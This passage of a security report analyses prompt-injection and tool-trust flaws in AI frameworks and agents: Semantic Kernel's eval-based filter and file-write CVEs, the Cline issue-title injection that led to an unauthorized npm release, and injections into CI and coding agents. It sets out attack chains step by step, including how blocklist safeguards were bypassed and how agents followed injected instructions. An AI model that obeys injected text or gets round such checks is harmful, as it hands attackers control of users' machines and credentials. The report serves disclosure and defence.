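NVIDIA concluded that developers must treat generated code as untrusted and run it in a sandbox. A sandbox limits what any program can reach, even one that a filter would fail to recognise as harmful. NVIDIA recommends isolating each execution, so that a hostile program affects only one session or user. It rates running the code alongside the application as high risk, in a container on the same machine as medium risk, and on a separate machine as low risk. The team had seen the problem well beyond PandasAI, and in October 2025 NVIDIA described the use of `exec` or `eval` on a model's output as one of its most serious recurring findings.

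The objection to sandboxes is that they make a tool slower, less capable and harder to install. PandasAI's own sandbox has some of these drawbacks. According to PandasAI's *Privacy & Security*, a developer has to install an additional package and keep Docker, a program for running containers, running. The sandbox has no network access, so generated code can't fetch today's exchange rates during an analysis. It also limits the code's computing resources, which could be a problem with a very large table.

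Starting a sandbox also uses resources. Pigment (2026), a business-planning software company, found that it could avoid wasting them by checking a program's imports with a simple text search before creating a container. Filters suit this job because the container still provides protection if the search misses something. Pigment warns against relying on the search for security, since approving pandas may indirectly give a program access to modules that control the operating system.

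NVIDIA acknowledges operational trade-offs but considers the security benefits far greater. It gives no measurements of either, so this is a judgement about priorities. The judgement is hard to dispute for a public website, where any visitor could take over the server. The trade-offs carry more weight for an analyst who studies their own data on their own laptop, because nobody else could type a hostile question. Even then, the earlier PandasAI flaw is a reason for caution with tables from other people.

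The drawbacks of a sandbox also depend on where it runs. In December 2024 NVIDIA proposed running generated Plotly code in the user's web browser with Pyodide, a browser-based version of Python. The server then needs less computing power, and a hostile program stays in one user's browser because browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. This suits a tool like Vanna, where the user is about to see the data in the chart anyway. It is less suitable when the analysis needs a huge table or records that the user is not allowed to see.

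### How the two projects handle generated code today

Vanna released version 2.0, a complete rewrite, in November 2025. The model now works by calling tools, and Vanna checks whether the user has permission to use each one. Vanna's *Custom Charts* describes a chart tool to which the model supplies a file name, a chart type, two column names and a title. Vanna warns that this page is AI-generated and may be inaccurate. If the description is right, the chart tool, like the arithmetic parser, needs no Python from the model. This suggests that Vanna originally used generated code for many charts that did not need it.

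However, the old code is still in the package. VulDB's *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* (2026), submitted in March, describes how a prompt injection could still get Python into the chart code and from there to `exec`. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4511* (2026) places the flaw in Vanna's folder of legacy code, in versions up to 2.0.2, and records that the maintainers did not respond to the report. On 29 March 2026, eight days after that CVE was published, Vanna's owner archived the code repository, making it read-only, so a fix is unlikely to appear there.

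Applications that still call the old chart functions are most clearly at risk. Vanna's *Migration Guide* describes an adapter that connects an existing installation to the new system, but the tools it lists for the adapter run SQL and manage saved examples, and none of them generates charts.

PandasAI's sandbox is optional, though its documentation strongly recommends it for public applications, untrusted input, sensitive data and production use. Developers have to create the sandbox and pass it to PandasAI themselves. If they don't, version 3.0 runs the model's code through `exec` with all of Python's built-in functions available, according to VulDB's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* (2026). The same report attributes this to a redesign in which the maintainers removed the old import checks in favour of the Docker sandbox but never made the sandbox the default.

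This flaw is CVE-2026-4998. OpenCVE's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI Chat Message code_executor.py CodeExecutor.execute code injection* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.3 and notes that Sinaptik AI did not respond to the report. Anyone who upgraded to version 3.0 without setting up Docker lost the import checks and had no sandbox to replace them.

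## An agent framework that trusted the model's tool arguments: Semantic Kernel

Vanna 2.0 has the model supply a chart type and two column names instead of a Python program. This gives an attacker much less room than letting the model write code, but only if the software treats what the model supplies as plain values. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, had two flaws that came from trusting values supplied by the model. In one, the framework inserted a city name from the model into a line of Python and ran it. In the other, it let the model choose where to save a file on the computer running the agent.

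Microsoft's security researchers found both flaws and explained them in a blog post on 7 May 2026, about three months after the framework's developers released fixes.

### How a framework connects a model to functions

A language model only outputs text, so a framework has to translate between that text and the functions in a developer's program. The developer registers a function as a tool, and the framework sends the model a description of it along with the user's request. For a hotel search, a simplified description might be:

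```json
{"name": "search_hotels",
 "description": "Find hotels in the collection.",
 "parameters": {"city": {"type": "string",
                         "description": "The city to search."}}}
```

If the user asks for hotels in Paris, the model replies with a structured request:

```json
{"name": "search_hotels", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}
```

The framework looks up the function with that name, calls it with the value "Paris", and returns the result to the model, which writes an answer for the user. LoLLMs handled its calculator in much the same way.

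The description constrains the model only loosely. In Semantic Kernel's source code, Microsoft (2025) gives each parameter a name, a description and a type. The standard search tool takes a text query and two whole numbers, the number of results to return and the number to skip. A type check can reject code passed as a number, but not code passed as a city name, because code is also text.

### How a city name became Python

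The first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in how Semantic Kernel searched its in-memory vector store. A vector store holds records with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a program can find records similar to a request. The in-memory version keeps the records and embeddings in the program's own memory instead of a separate database.

To demonstrate the flaw, Microsoft's researchers built a hotel-finding agent with a `search_hotels` tool. When the model called the tool, Semantic Kernel first narrowed the collection down to hotels in the right city and then ranked those by similarity. For Paris, it wrote the first step as this piece of Python:

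```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A `lambda` is a short function without a name. This one takes a hotel record, `x`, and checks whether its city is Paris. Semantic Kernel built the line as text, with the model's value between the quotation marks, and passed it to `eval`.

The mistake is the same as in the careless SQL command that broke for a customer called O'Brien. A search for the Italian city of L'Aquila would fail in the same way, and a carefully chosen value could add code to the filter. As a harmless stand-in, suppose that the finished line is:

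```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' or x.city == 'Rome'
```

The model still supplies only one argument, `city`, but part of it now runs as code. In this example, the only effect is that the search also returns some hotels in Rome.

In June 2025, Microsoft introduced lambdas for filtering in Semantic Kernel (Microsoft, 2025). They were a more expressive replacement for an older system in which a developer passed the field name and the value as separate arguments, much as in a parameterized query. A lambda that a developer writes is as trustworthy as the rest of their program, but letting the framework build one from text that an attacker could influence was dangerous.

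### Why the existing check did not hold

The developers of Semantic Kernel had foreseen that a filter might contain hostile code. Before running one, the framework parsed it into a tree of its elements, as the arithmetic parser described earlier does, and applied three safeguards:

1. It accepted only lambda expressions, which excluded import statements and other complete blocks of code.
2. It searched the tree for names on a blocklist, such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`.
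3. It ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed.

The researchers got past all three. The requirement for a lambda applied only to the outermost element, and a lambda can contain almost any expression. For example, `lambda x: date.today()` has the right form though it has nothing to do with hotels. The blocklist lacked several names the researchers used. Removing the built-in functions failed as it had in the LoLLMs calculator, because the hostile code could reach Python's module loader through an ordinary value.

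Microsoft also found a gap that the attack didn't need. The check looked at plain names and at attributes, which follow a dot, but ignored lookups written with square brackets. An attacker might therefore have evaded the blocklist by using brackets to look up a blocked name.

PandasAI's filters failed for similar reasons, but PandasAI had to allow much of Python for its analyses. A hotel filter needs only comparisons and a few keywords such as `and` and `or`, so Semantic Kernel could have used a strict allowlist from the start without losing anything users wanted.

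### What the hotel demonstration showed

The researchers gave the agent a single prompt that told it to call the hotel search with a hostile value for the city. The model, which ran locally, made the call. Semantic Kernel built the filter, approved it and ran it, which opened the Windows Calculator on the computer running the agent. Security researchers often use Calculator to show that their code has run because it is harmless and easy to see.

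The demonstration proves that a prompt could cause operating system commands to run without a malicious attachment or a memory error like fingerd's. It is weaker evidence of how often such an attack would succeed in practice, because Microsoft chose both the agent and the model and reports no success rate for other models. A model that refused to put code in the city field would have stopped this attempt.

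The demonstration used a direct injection, but Microsoft's conditions for an attack require only that the attacker have some way to influence the agent's input. An indirect injection might therefore work too if the hotel finder also read emails or web pages.

### Who was exposed, and how Microsoft repaired the filter

According to Microsoft, an agent was vulnerable if it met all of these conditions:

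- It used Semantic Kernel's Python package.
- The package was older than version 1.39.4.
- Its search tool relied on the in-memory vector store and the default filter settings.

The last condition probably excluded many large applications. Microsoft's documentation describes the in-memory store as useful for prototypes and for work that needs very fast data access. But prototypes sometimes end up in public use. The CVE record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), advises anyone who can't upgrade to avoid the store in production.

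Developers didn't have to rewrite their agents, only to install version 1.39.4 or later. Microsoft describes the repair as four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of code elements | Permits comparisons, `and`/`or` logic, arithmetic, fixed values and other safe elements |
| Allowlist of function calls | Permits a call only if the function is on a list of safe ones |
| Blocklist of attributes | Rejects the internal links that lead from a value to the rest of Python |
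| Restriction on names | Permits the filter to refer to the record, `x`, and to nothing else by name |

Three of these layers define what a filter may contain. The blocklist usefully supplements them because a filter has to read attributes such as `x.city`, and the other layers might let a dangerous attribute through.

The developers made the changes over several releases. NewReleases, a service that tracks software updates, lists an improvement to the in-memory filter before version 1.39.1. Version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic", which probably means the developers switched from forbidding dangerous elements to permitting safe ones. The official advisory links only to the change in version 1.39.4, which Miggo describes as a blocklist of dangerous attributes, and doesn't mention the two earlier changes. A developer who read only the advisory could have concluded that Microsoft had patched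 one blocklist with another. The developers refined the filter again in version 1.41.0, in March 2026.

None of the four layers, as Microsoft describes them, would reject the filter that returned hotels in both Paris and Rome, because it contains only permitted comparisons. As of April 2026, Semantic Kernel's source code handles this separately by passing each value through Python's `repr` function before adding it to the filter. For text, `repr` adds quotation marks and escapes any characters that would otherwise end the text early. L'Aquila then works as a city name, and an attempt to add Rome becomes one long city name that matches no hotel. This is the closest the design comes to a parameterized query, and it removes the original mistake. The four layers limit the damage if someone gets code into a filter by another route.

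Microsoft's (2026) vulnerability entry of 10 March describes applications that let users submit filter strings directly, for example as search options. An attacker could exploit those applications without involving a language model.

### A file-transfer function that the model could call

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, affected SessionsPythonPlugin, a part of Semantic Kernel that did use a sandbox. The plugin lets an agent run Python in isolated environments in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with its own file system. Code running there cannot access the host, the machine that runs the agent.

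The plugin also has functions that run on the host and move files into and out of the sandbox, so that an analyst can, for example, upload a spreadsheet and download a chart. In the version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, the developers had accidentally labeled the download function `[KernelFunction]`, which made the framework offer it to the model as a tool. The tool's parameters included the location on the host where the file should go, and the function saved the file there without checking the location.

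Microsoft describes an attack with three steps:

1. An injected instruction has the agent create a script inside the sandbox, using the tool for running Python. The script can't harm the host from there.
2. Another instruction has the agent download the script and save it in the host's Windows Startup folder.
3. The next time a user signs in to the host, Windows runs the script.

Operating systems and applications automatically run some files because of where they are, such as in the Startup folder. A script saved there runs at the next sign-in without anyone opening it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592*, an AI-generated vulnerability report, names other possible targets, including startup scripts, configuration files and the application's own program files. If an attacker replaces a file that the application loads, the attacker's code runs the next time the application loads it.

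Writing a file is a slower and less certain route to code execution than `eval`. The attacker has to wait for a sign-in or a restart, which may take weeks on a server. The agent also needs permission to write to a suitable folder, so running it under an account with only the permissions it needs could block the attack. But the delay may make the attack harder to trace, because the script runs long after the conversation in which the agent wrote it.

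The sandbox worked correctly. The attacker didn't need a flaw in its isolation, because the agent moved the file to the host with a function built for that purpose. LangChain's advice to keep secrets out of the sandbox wouldn't have helped, since the target was the host.

The upload function had a related flaw in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any file path on the host, so an injected instruction could make the agent copy a private login key into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read it.

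### How Microsoft closed the file route

The main fix was to remove the `[KernelFunction]` label from the download function. The framework no longer offers the function to the model, but a developer's own code can still call it. Microsoft considers this change alone enough to break the whole attack.

Microsoft also added a check on the file's location for developers who call the function themselves. The check works out the full path before comparing it with a list of permitted folders. The order matters because a path like `reports/../settings.txt` appears to be in the `reports` folder, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file is outside it. Wiz adds that uploads are now off by default.

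The flaw affected versions of the .NET software before 1.71.0. For people who couldn't upgrade, the CVE record, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), suggests a function invocation filter. Microsoft's *What are Filters?* explains that this is code that runs each time the framework invokes a function. A developer can use it to check the file path and refuse any location that isn't on an allowlist.

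PT Security's *Bypassing the CVE-2026-25592 Patch in Microsoft Semantic Kernel* summarises research describing six ways to bypass the patch. It lists Semantic Kernel versions 1.47.0 to 1.48.0, which are older than the patched version, 1.71.0, so it is poor evidence that 1.71.0 is still vulnerable. It also lists Microsoft's Agent Framework 1.0, a separate product.

### Severity, dates and exploitation

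| | CVE-2026-26030 | CVE-2026-25592 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model controlled | A value in a search filter | The location of a file on the host |
| Route to execution | Immediate, through `eval` | Delayed, through a file that the host later runs |
| CVE record published | 19 February 2026 | 6 February 2026 |
| Fixed version | Python 1.39.4 | .NET 1.71.0 |
| Severity in the CVE record | 10 | 10 |
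| Severity elsewhere | 9.9 (Microsoft) | 9.9 (OSV) |

The CVE records, Microsoft's entry and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) all rate the individual factors identically, so the two scores for each flaw don't reflect a disagreement about the danger. The standard CVSS formula turns those ratings into 9.9. According to one of the ratings, the attacker needs an ordinary user account, but Microsoft's entry for the filter flaw also states that an attacker would not need to sign in. In practice, whether an attacker needs an account depends on whether the application has a login.

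No attacker is confirmed to have used either flaw. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed them in February 2026. Microsoft's entry of 10 March lists the filter flaw as not exploited and unlikely to be exploited. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, also AI-generated, found no confirmed attacks either.

But Vulners, which collects vulnerability data, dates public exploit code for the filter flaw to 24 February, five days after the CVE record and more than two months before Microsoft's blog post. Anyone who waited for the post's full explanation before upgrading would have been exposed in the meantime. Upgrading also doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so Microsoft advises owners to check the whole period in which they ran a vulnerable version for signs of compromise, such as an agent that unexpectedly started a command line or saved a script in a Startup folder.

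### Was the model at fault?

Microsoft attributes the vulnerability in both cases to the framework's trust in the model's tool calls. In its view, the model worked as designed when it turned ordinary language into those calls. Microsoft advises developers to treat every argument that a model can influence as though an attacker had written it.

The repairs support this view, since Microsoft changed only the framework and the changes protect an agent whichever model it uses. Some applications were vulnerable to the filter attack without a model. Even without an attacker, a model that could save files anywhere on the host might have overwritten something important by mistake.

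Other frameworks had comparable problems in 2026. In June, Microsoft (2026) disclosed AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio in which a web page opened by a browsing agent could reach a local service and start programs on the host. LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, had flaws that combined SQL injection with unsafe loading of saved data, according to a newsletter by afadeev.

Both attacks depended on the model following hostile instructions, so it is too generous to say that the model behaved as designed. Nobody building a hotel finder wants the model to send Python code as the name of a city. A more resistant model would have made the attacks harder, just as OpenAI's model twice frustrated Reiner's attempts on LoLLMs. Microsoft recommends screening prompts for hostile intent as well as monitoring the host. But Microsoft is right that the repair belongs in the framework,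 which can treat a city name as text every time, whereas a model might not refuse a hostile instruction.

The argument is strongest for tools whose proper inputs are easy to define. A framework can check that a city is only text or that a file stays in a particular folder. It can't do the same for a tool that runs Python, because a malicious program is as valid an input as a harmless one. In the file attack, the agent used such a tool to create the script, and no check on the form of the input would have distinguished that script from a legitimate one.

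## From an issue title to an unauthorized software release: Cline

The Semantic Kernel attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but an actual intruder attacked Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On 17 February 2026, the intruder used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The theft probably began with an agent that sorted Cline's bug reports and read text from anyone with a GitHub account.

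### 21 December 2025: an agent with a shell

Cline's developers work on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Anyone with an account there can open an issue, a public bug report or request with a title and a description. GitHub also runs CI pipelines. A project's maintainers define these in workflows, files that list the jobs to run and the events that start them.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue. Claude was supposed to analyse the issue and write a first reply. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, published the settings. In shortened form, the important ones were:

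```yaml
allowed_non_write_users: "*"
allowedTools: "Bash,Read,Write,Edit,..."
prompt: "... Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

The first line let any GitHub user start the agent, not only people with permission to change Cline's code. The second gave the agent Bash, a shell. The third copied the issue's title into the prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions. Saoud Rizwan of Cline later called such a setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (*Post-mortem*, 2026).

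The maintainers had limited the job in other ways. It could read the source code but not change it, and the only valuable secret it held was a key for Anthropic's models. An attacker who took over the job could not have released a new version of Cline from it.

By early December, the security company Aikido had already warned publicly about agents in CI pipelines that read issues and can run commands. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Aikido advised developers to limit the agents' tools, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*.

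### How a title could lead to a release

Khan found the flaw in late December and worked out how an attacker could get from the issue-sorting job to Cline's releases:

1. Injected text. The attacker opens an issue whose title contains an instruction to the agent. This is an indirect prompt injection.
2. Code in the sorting job. The instruction leads Claude to install a software package that the attacker has prepared. The package contains a script that runs during installation.
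3. A shared build cache. The attacker's code leaves altered files in a store that Cline's nightly release job also uses.
4. Stolen credentials. The release job loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code. The code copies the tokens that the job uses to publish software.
5. An altered package. The attacker publishes a new version with a stolen token, and users install it as an ordinary update.

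Installation scripts are a normal feature of npm, the main registry and installer for JavaScript packages. A package can name a command in its settings file, `package.json`, and npm runs that command when someone installs the package. A harmless one would be:

```json
{"scripts": {"preinstall": "date"}}
```

Installing this package runs a script that prints the date. Claude decides only whether to install the package, because the script runs during installation, before the model can inspect it. The package could also appear to come from Cline. GitHub lets people copy a project, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that a change saved in the copy is also reachable through the original project's address.

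Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude ran the code in every attempt. He didn't attack the real repository, so his tests confirm only the first two steps. He inferred the rest from how GitHub works.

The cache connects a job with few permissions to one with many. Builds repeatedly fetch the same packages, so GitHub stores files from one job for later jobs to reuse. Each entry has a key, and a job that requests that key receives whatever files the entry contains. All workflows that run on a project's main branch share one cache, even those that don't deliberately use it.

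A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries that the release job uses, then store altered files under the same keys. GitHub used to make these deletions only once every 24 hours. In November 2025 it began making them immediately, and Khan points out that an attacker could now do everything within minutes, in a single run.

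The nightly job published test versions, but its tokens gave the same access as those for normal releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for code-editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both kinds of release. npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used the same package for both.

The injected title is the only part of the attack that is prompt injection. It led to remote code execution because the maintainers had given the issue-sorting agent a shell. The shared cache, the powerful nightly tokens and the use of a stolen token to publish are ordinary CI weaknesses, and they would have helped anyone who got code into that job by other means. Khan likewise notes that the techniques were all well documented. The agent made it much easier to get in, because an attacker only had to file a bug report. Previously, attackers had to contribute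 code, take over a maintainer's account or exploit a badly configured build.

### 1 January to 9 February: reports without a reply

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and sent a last email on 7 February. The only response he received was a ticket number.

Someone else tried the attack on 28 January. An account called `glthub-actions`, with a lowercase L where "github" has an i, opened an issue in Cline's real repository with an injection in its title. The account's owner closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the pattern from Cacheract, a tool he had written and published to demonstrate attacks on the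 cache.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. A maintainer who read the January report could have done the same, because switching off an optional helper for bug reports would not have stopped anyone from using Cline.

### 9 to 17 February: the wrong token

Removing the workflow kept new attackers out but did not invalidate tokens that someone might already have stolen, so Cline also tried to replace its publishing credentials. It succeeded with the two extension stores, but on npm the team deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team had checked a management page that showed no active tokens for the organisation, but Rizwan explains that the page did not list the exposed token.

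Cline also received a warning through Khan, who got an anonymous email on 10 February from someone claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all the credentials and that its audit had found no unauthorized releases. The sender had working npm credentials, but the OpenVSX token had stopped working the day before the email, if Rizwan's dates are correct.

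At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the intruder used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was identical to version 2.2.3, but the intruder had added one installation script, which installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's computer.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases, flagged the new version after 14 minutes. It stood out because someone had published it manually from a user account, whereas earlier releases came from Cline's automated pipeline with a signed record of their origin (Likhith, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, 2026). But users kept receiving it for almost eight hours. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30 (OSV, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script*, 2026). That day Cline told Khan about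 the mistake with the token and admitted that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

### What is known about the intruder's route

In the fullest outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI tool called Raptor to search a public archive of GitHub activity. The search recovered the deleted issue of 28 January and traced the package named in the issue's title to a copy of Cline belonging to `glthub-actions`.

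The issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article, but its title closely matched text from Khan's tests. Khan told Bargury that his test repository had been public until recently. Bargury concludes that the intruder probably found the attack by watching Khan's GitHub activity. This is plausible, and if so, the method was exposed even though the report was private.

The investigation needed correcting along the way. Khan clarified that two other accounts were his and denied owning `glthub-actions`, according to *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, the first post about the investigation. In a later update to his article, partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan stressed that he had run his demonstration on a copy of Cline's repository.

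Khan, Cline and Bargury agree about the flaw and the release of 17 February but differ in how firmly they connect the two. Khan called the issue-sorting workflow "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done and then says that a third party used the token, but not how that party got it. Bargury is highly confident that `glthub-actions` stole the credentials and published the altered package.

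| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tried the injection on Cline's real repository | The issue of 28 January, recovered from an archive | Established |
| Claude followed the instruction | It did so in all of Khan's tests on a copy, but none of the three accounts includes a log of the real run | Inferred |
| The intruder altered the build cache | Nightly jobs failed with signs typical of Khan's tool | Inferred, with good evidence |
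| The npm token came from the nightly job | The job held the token, and the failures fit the method | Inferred |
| The same person opened the issue and published 2.3.0 | The sequence of events | Inferred |
| An unauthorized person published 2.3.0 with a token that Cline had failed to revoke | Cline's own account and npm's release records | Established |

Bargury's report also dates the theft of the credentials too early, to 03:51 UTC on 28 January, when the issue appeared. The nightly job ran at around 2 a.m. UTC, so an attacker using the cache would have had to wait until at least the following night. The failures that Khan noticed began three days after the issue appeared.

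The intruder's motive is even less certain. Bargury thinks `glthub-actions` was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The altered Cline package contained no malware, and the account had also targeted a test repository that, according to Bargury, the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. But bug hunters normally report the flaws they find, and nobody has explained why this one would publish a package to thousands of users. The Hacker News (2026) described both the culprit and the aim as unclear.

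### How much harm the release did

Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. The security start-up grith titled its article *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), although the article itself gives the figure as downloads. LWN, a Linux news site, then used the same title for a short item (2026) that described 4,000 installations.

The number of downloads can overstate the number of compromised machines, because build servers and security scanners also download packages, one computer may download the same version several times, and some users turn off installation scripts. It can also be too low, since a company may download a package once and install it on many computers.

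The 4,000 downloads are roughly what Cline would have had in eight hours on any other day, automated downloads included. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations, so some machines certainly ran the script, but nobody has published a count of them.

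Rizwan calls the payload benign and writes that OpenClaw is not a security risk. Likhith disagrees. OpenClaw can run commands and read files, and its background service keeps running after a restart, so an attacker who controlled it would have lasting access to the machine. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in older versions.

Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, considers the impact low and compares the attack to a prank. The script installed OpenClaw without setting up or starting its background service. LWN readers added that OpenClaw does nothing useful until someone connects it to a language model, and that the script fetched the latest version, not an old one with the flaw. Plate has the better argument about what the release did, because most of the dangers Likhith lists begin only when OpenClaw is running.

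Although the package was "benign", the intruder still ran a command on strangers' computers, which is remote code execution whatever the command does. The same script could have installed a program that steals passwords. If the intruder also had the tokens for the extension stores before Cline replaced them, a hostile update could have reached far more people. Snyk, a security partner of Cline's, notes that many of the extension's users have automatic updates switched on.

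The official advisory rates the severity as low, which is reasonable for a package that installed an unwanted but legitimate program. The rating doesn't cover the flaw in Cline's pipeline, and Bargury objects that a breach of this kind is as serious as a breach can be. The experts also disagreed about whether affected users should replace their passwords and keys. Plate saw no need, while Snyk recommended replacing any that were accessible on the machine. Snyk's advice takes some effort to follow, but it is sound even if the payload has been misjudged.

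Rizwan also states that nobody accessed or stole user data. The AI Incident Database's wording is more careful: Cline reported finding no evidence that user data had been exposed. Cline compared its releases with its source code, which is good evidence that there were no other unauthorized releases, but the comparison can't show what happened on users' computers.

### What Cline repaired

Cline's post-mortem of 24 February lists repairs to most of the chain:

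| Repair | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Removed the AI issue-sorting workflows | The injected title no longer reaches an agent, and no shell is there to run code |
| Future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell | An injection could still distort the agent's answer, but not run commands |
| Removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials | Altered files can't pass from another job into a release job |
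| Replaced all publishing credentials and revoked the old ones | Tokens already stolen stop working |
| Stopped using long-lived npm tokens | An intruder can't keep an npm token and publish with it days later |
| Tests each revoked credential itself instead of relying on a management page | The mistake of 9 February |

Cline was also setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports, with response deadlines. This addresses the failure that gave the intruder the most time.

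With npm's trusted publishing, a particular GitHub workflow proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential. npm also attaches a signed record that links the package to its source code. Likhith and Plate both found such records on earlier Cline releases, although grith writes that Cline was not using them before the attack and that adopting them would have prevented it. The important repair was to disable the older token method. Plate concludes that Cline had left that method on when it enabled trusted publishing, so the intruder could still use it.

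Short-lived credentials alone would not be enough, because an attacker who could still run code inside the release job could request a fresh credential and publish a package with a genuine record of origin. Keeping the cache out of release jobs prevents attackers from getting code into them through the cache.

Khan had also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name and account, so that the nightly tokens could not release the normal version. Cline's list does not include this separation. Rizwan writes only that the company is re-evaluating all its automation credentials. The separation would still be useful for the two extension stores, which the npm repair doesn't cover.

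### Other agents in CI pipelines

Cline was not unusual in letting any GitHub user start its agent. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found the same setting in Anthropic's official example of an issue-sorting workflow. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the option was risky and should be used only in workflows with very limited permissions. It is unknown whether Cline's maintainers copied the example, but they gave the agent an unrestricted shell, which was far more access than that advice allowed.

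RyotaK reported the problem to Anthropic on 17 January, while Khan was waiting for an answer from Cline. Even an agent with few permissions could leak secrets, because Anthropic's software posted a summary of the agent's work on a public page by default. Anthropic turned the summary off and made several other fixes. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways for an attacker to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, and still advises against letting strangers start the agent.

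In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how widespread such flaws were by building a program that traces text from outsiders through a workflow. The program flagged 519 possible flaws in 13,392 workflows that use AI, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker. They reported 187 previously unknown flaws to maintainers first and received 26 replies, so Khan's difficulty in getting an answer was not unusual.

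Wang and colleagues distinguish an agent that acts on hostile text itself, as Cline's could, from one whose answer goes to a script that acts on it. They found the second kind in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a model chose labels for each issue and a script applied them. A wrong label does little harm, but a script that used the model's answer to do something more powerful could be dangerous even if the agent had no shell. Removing the shell, as Cline promises to do, therefore protects a pipeline only if later steps also treat the agent's output as untrusted.

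In 2026, Novee Security found exposed CI agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. The company tested the agents in their default configurations, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that all three vendors responded with fixes or stricter settings.

Issue titles are only one way to reach such an agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on five live workflows using products from four AI providers. The most serious used configuration files, which tell an agent how to behave in a project. An outsider could include such a file in a proposed change to the code, and the agent loaded it before anyone had accepted the change, as though the project's owners had written it. The agent could then expose credentials or approve code it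 should have rejected. A coding agent on a developer's own computer also reads files that come with a project.

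## Coding agents that open hostile files on a developer's computer

A coding agent is supposed to run commands. When a developer asks one to get an unfamiliar project working, it reads the project's instructions, installs the software they list, starts the program and tries to fix whatever goes wrong. If a hostile file leads the agent to run a harmful command, there may be no faulty line of code to repair, unlike in Semantic Kernel's hotel search.

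Suppose that a project's README, the file of notes that introduces it, contains this harmless line:

```
Before the first start, run `date`.
```

An agent asked to set up a project does what its user wants when it runs the setup command, but it might also run a hostile command that looks equally routine.

### What the agent inherits from its user

A coding agent normally runs under the developer's own account. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes such agents as having the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. The operating system checks which account a command comes from, not whether a person or a model chose it. On a typical developer's computer, the agent therefore has access to:

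- Files, including the source code of other projects and the shell history, a record of past commands that sometimes contains passwords.
- Keys, such as the SSH keys that log the developer in to other machines.
- Tokens for cloud services, code-hosting sites and package registries. Many of these are in environment variables, where MathGPT kept its API key.
- The network, which the agent needs for downloading packages and which an attacker can use for sending data out.

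Cline kept its publishing tokens out of the job that ran its agent, but a developer who publishes software from a laptop may have such tokens in the user account that the agent runs under.

Companies have also given agents more access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services was routine by May 2026, though Anthropic would have refused to do so a year earlier. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It credits better training and safeguards with making failures less likely, but these don't limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

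### A repository that does not contain the payload

0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated in June 2026 how little a hostile project needs to contain. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built a repository that looked like an ordinary deployment tool. The attack went through these stages:

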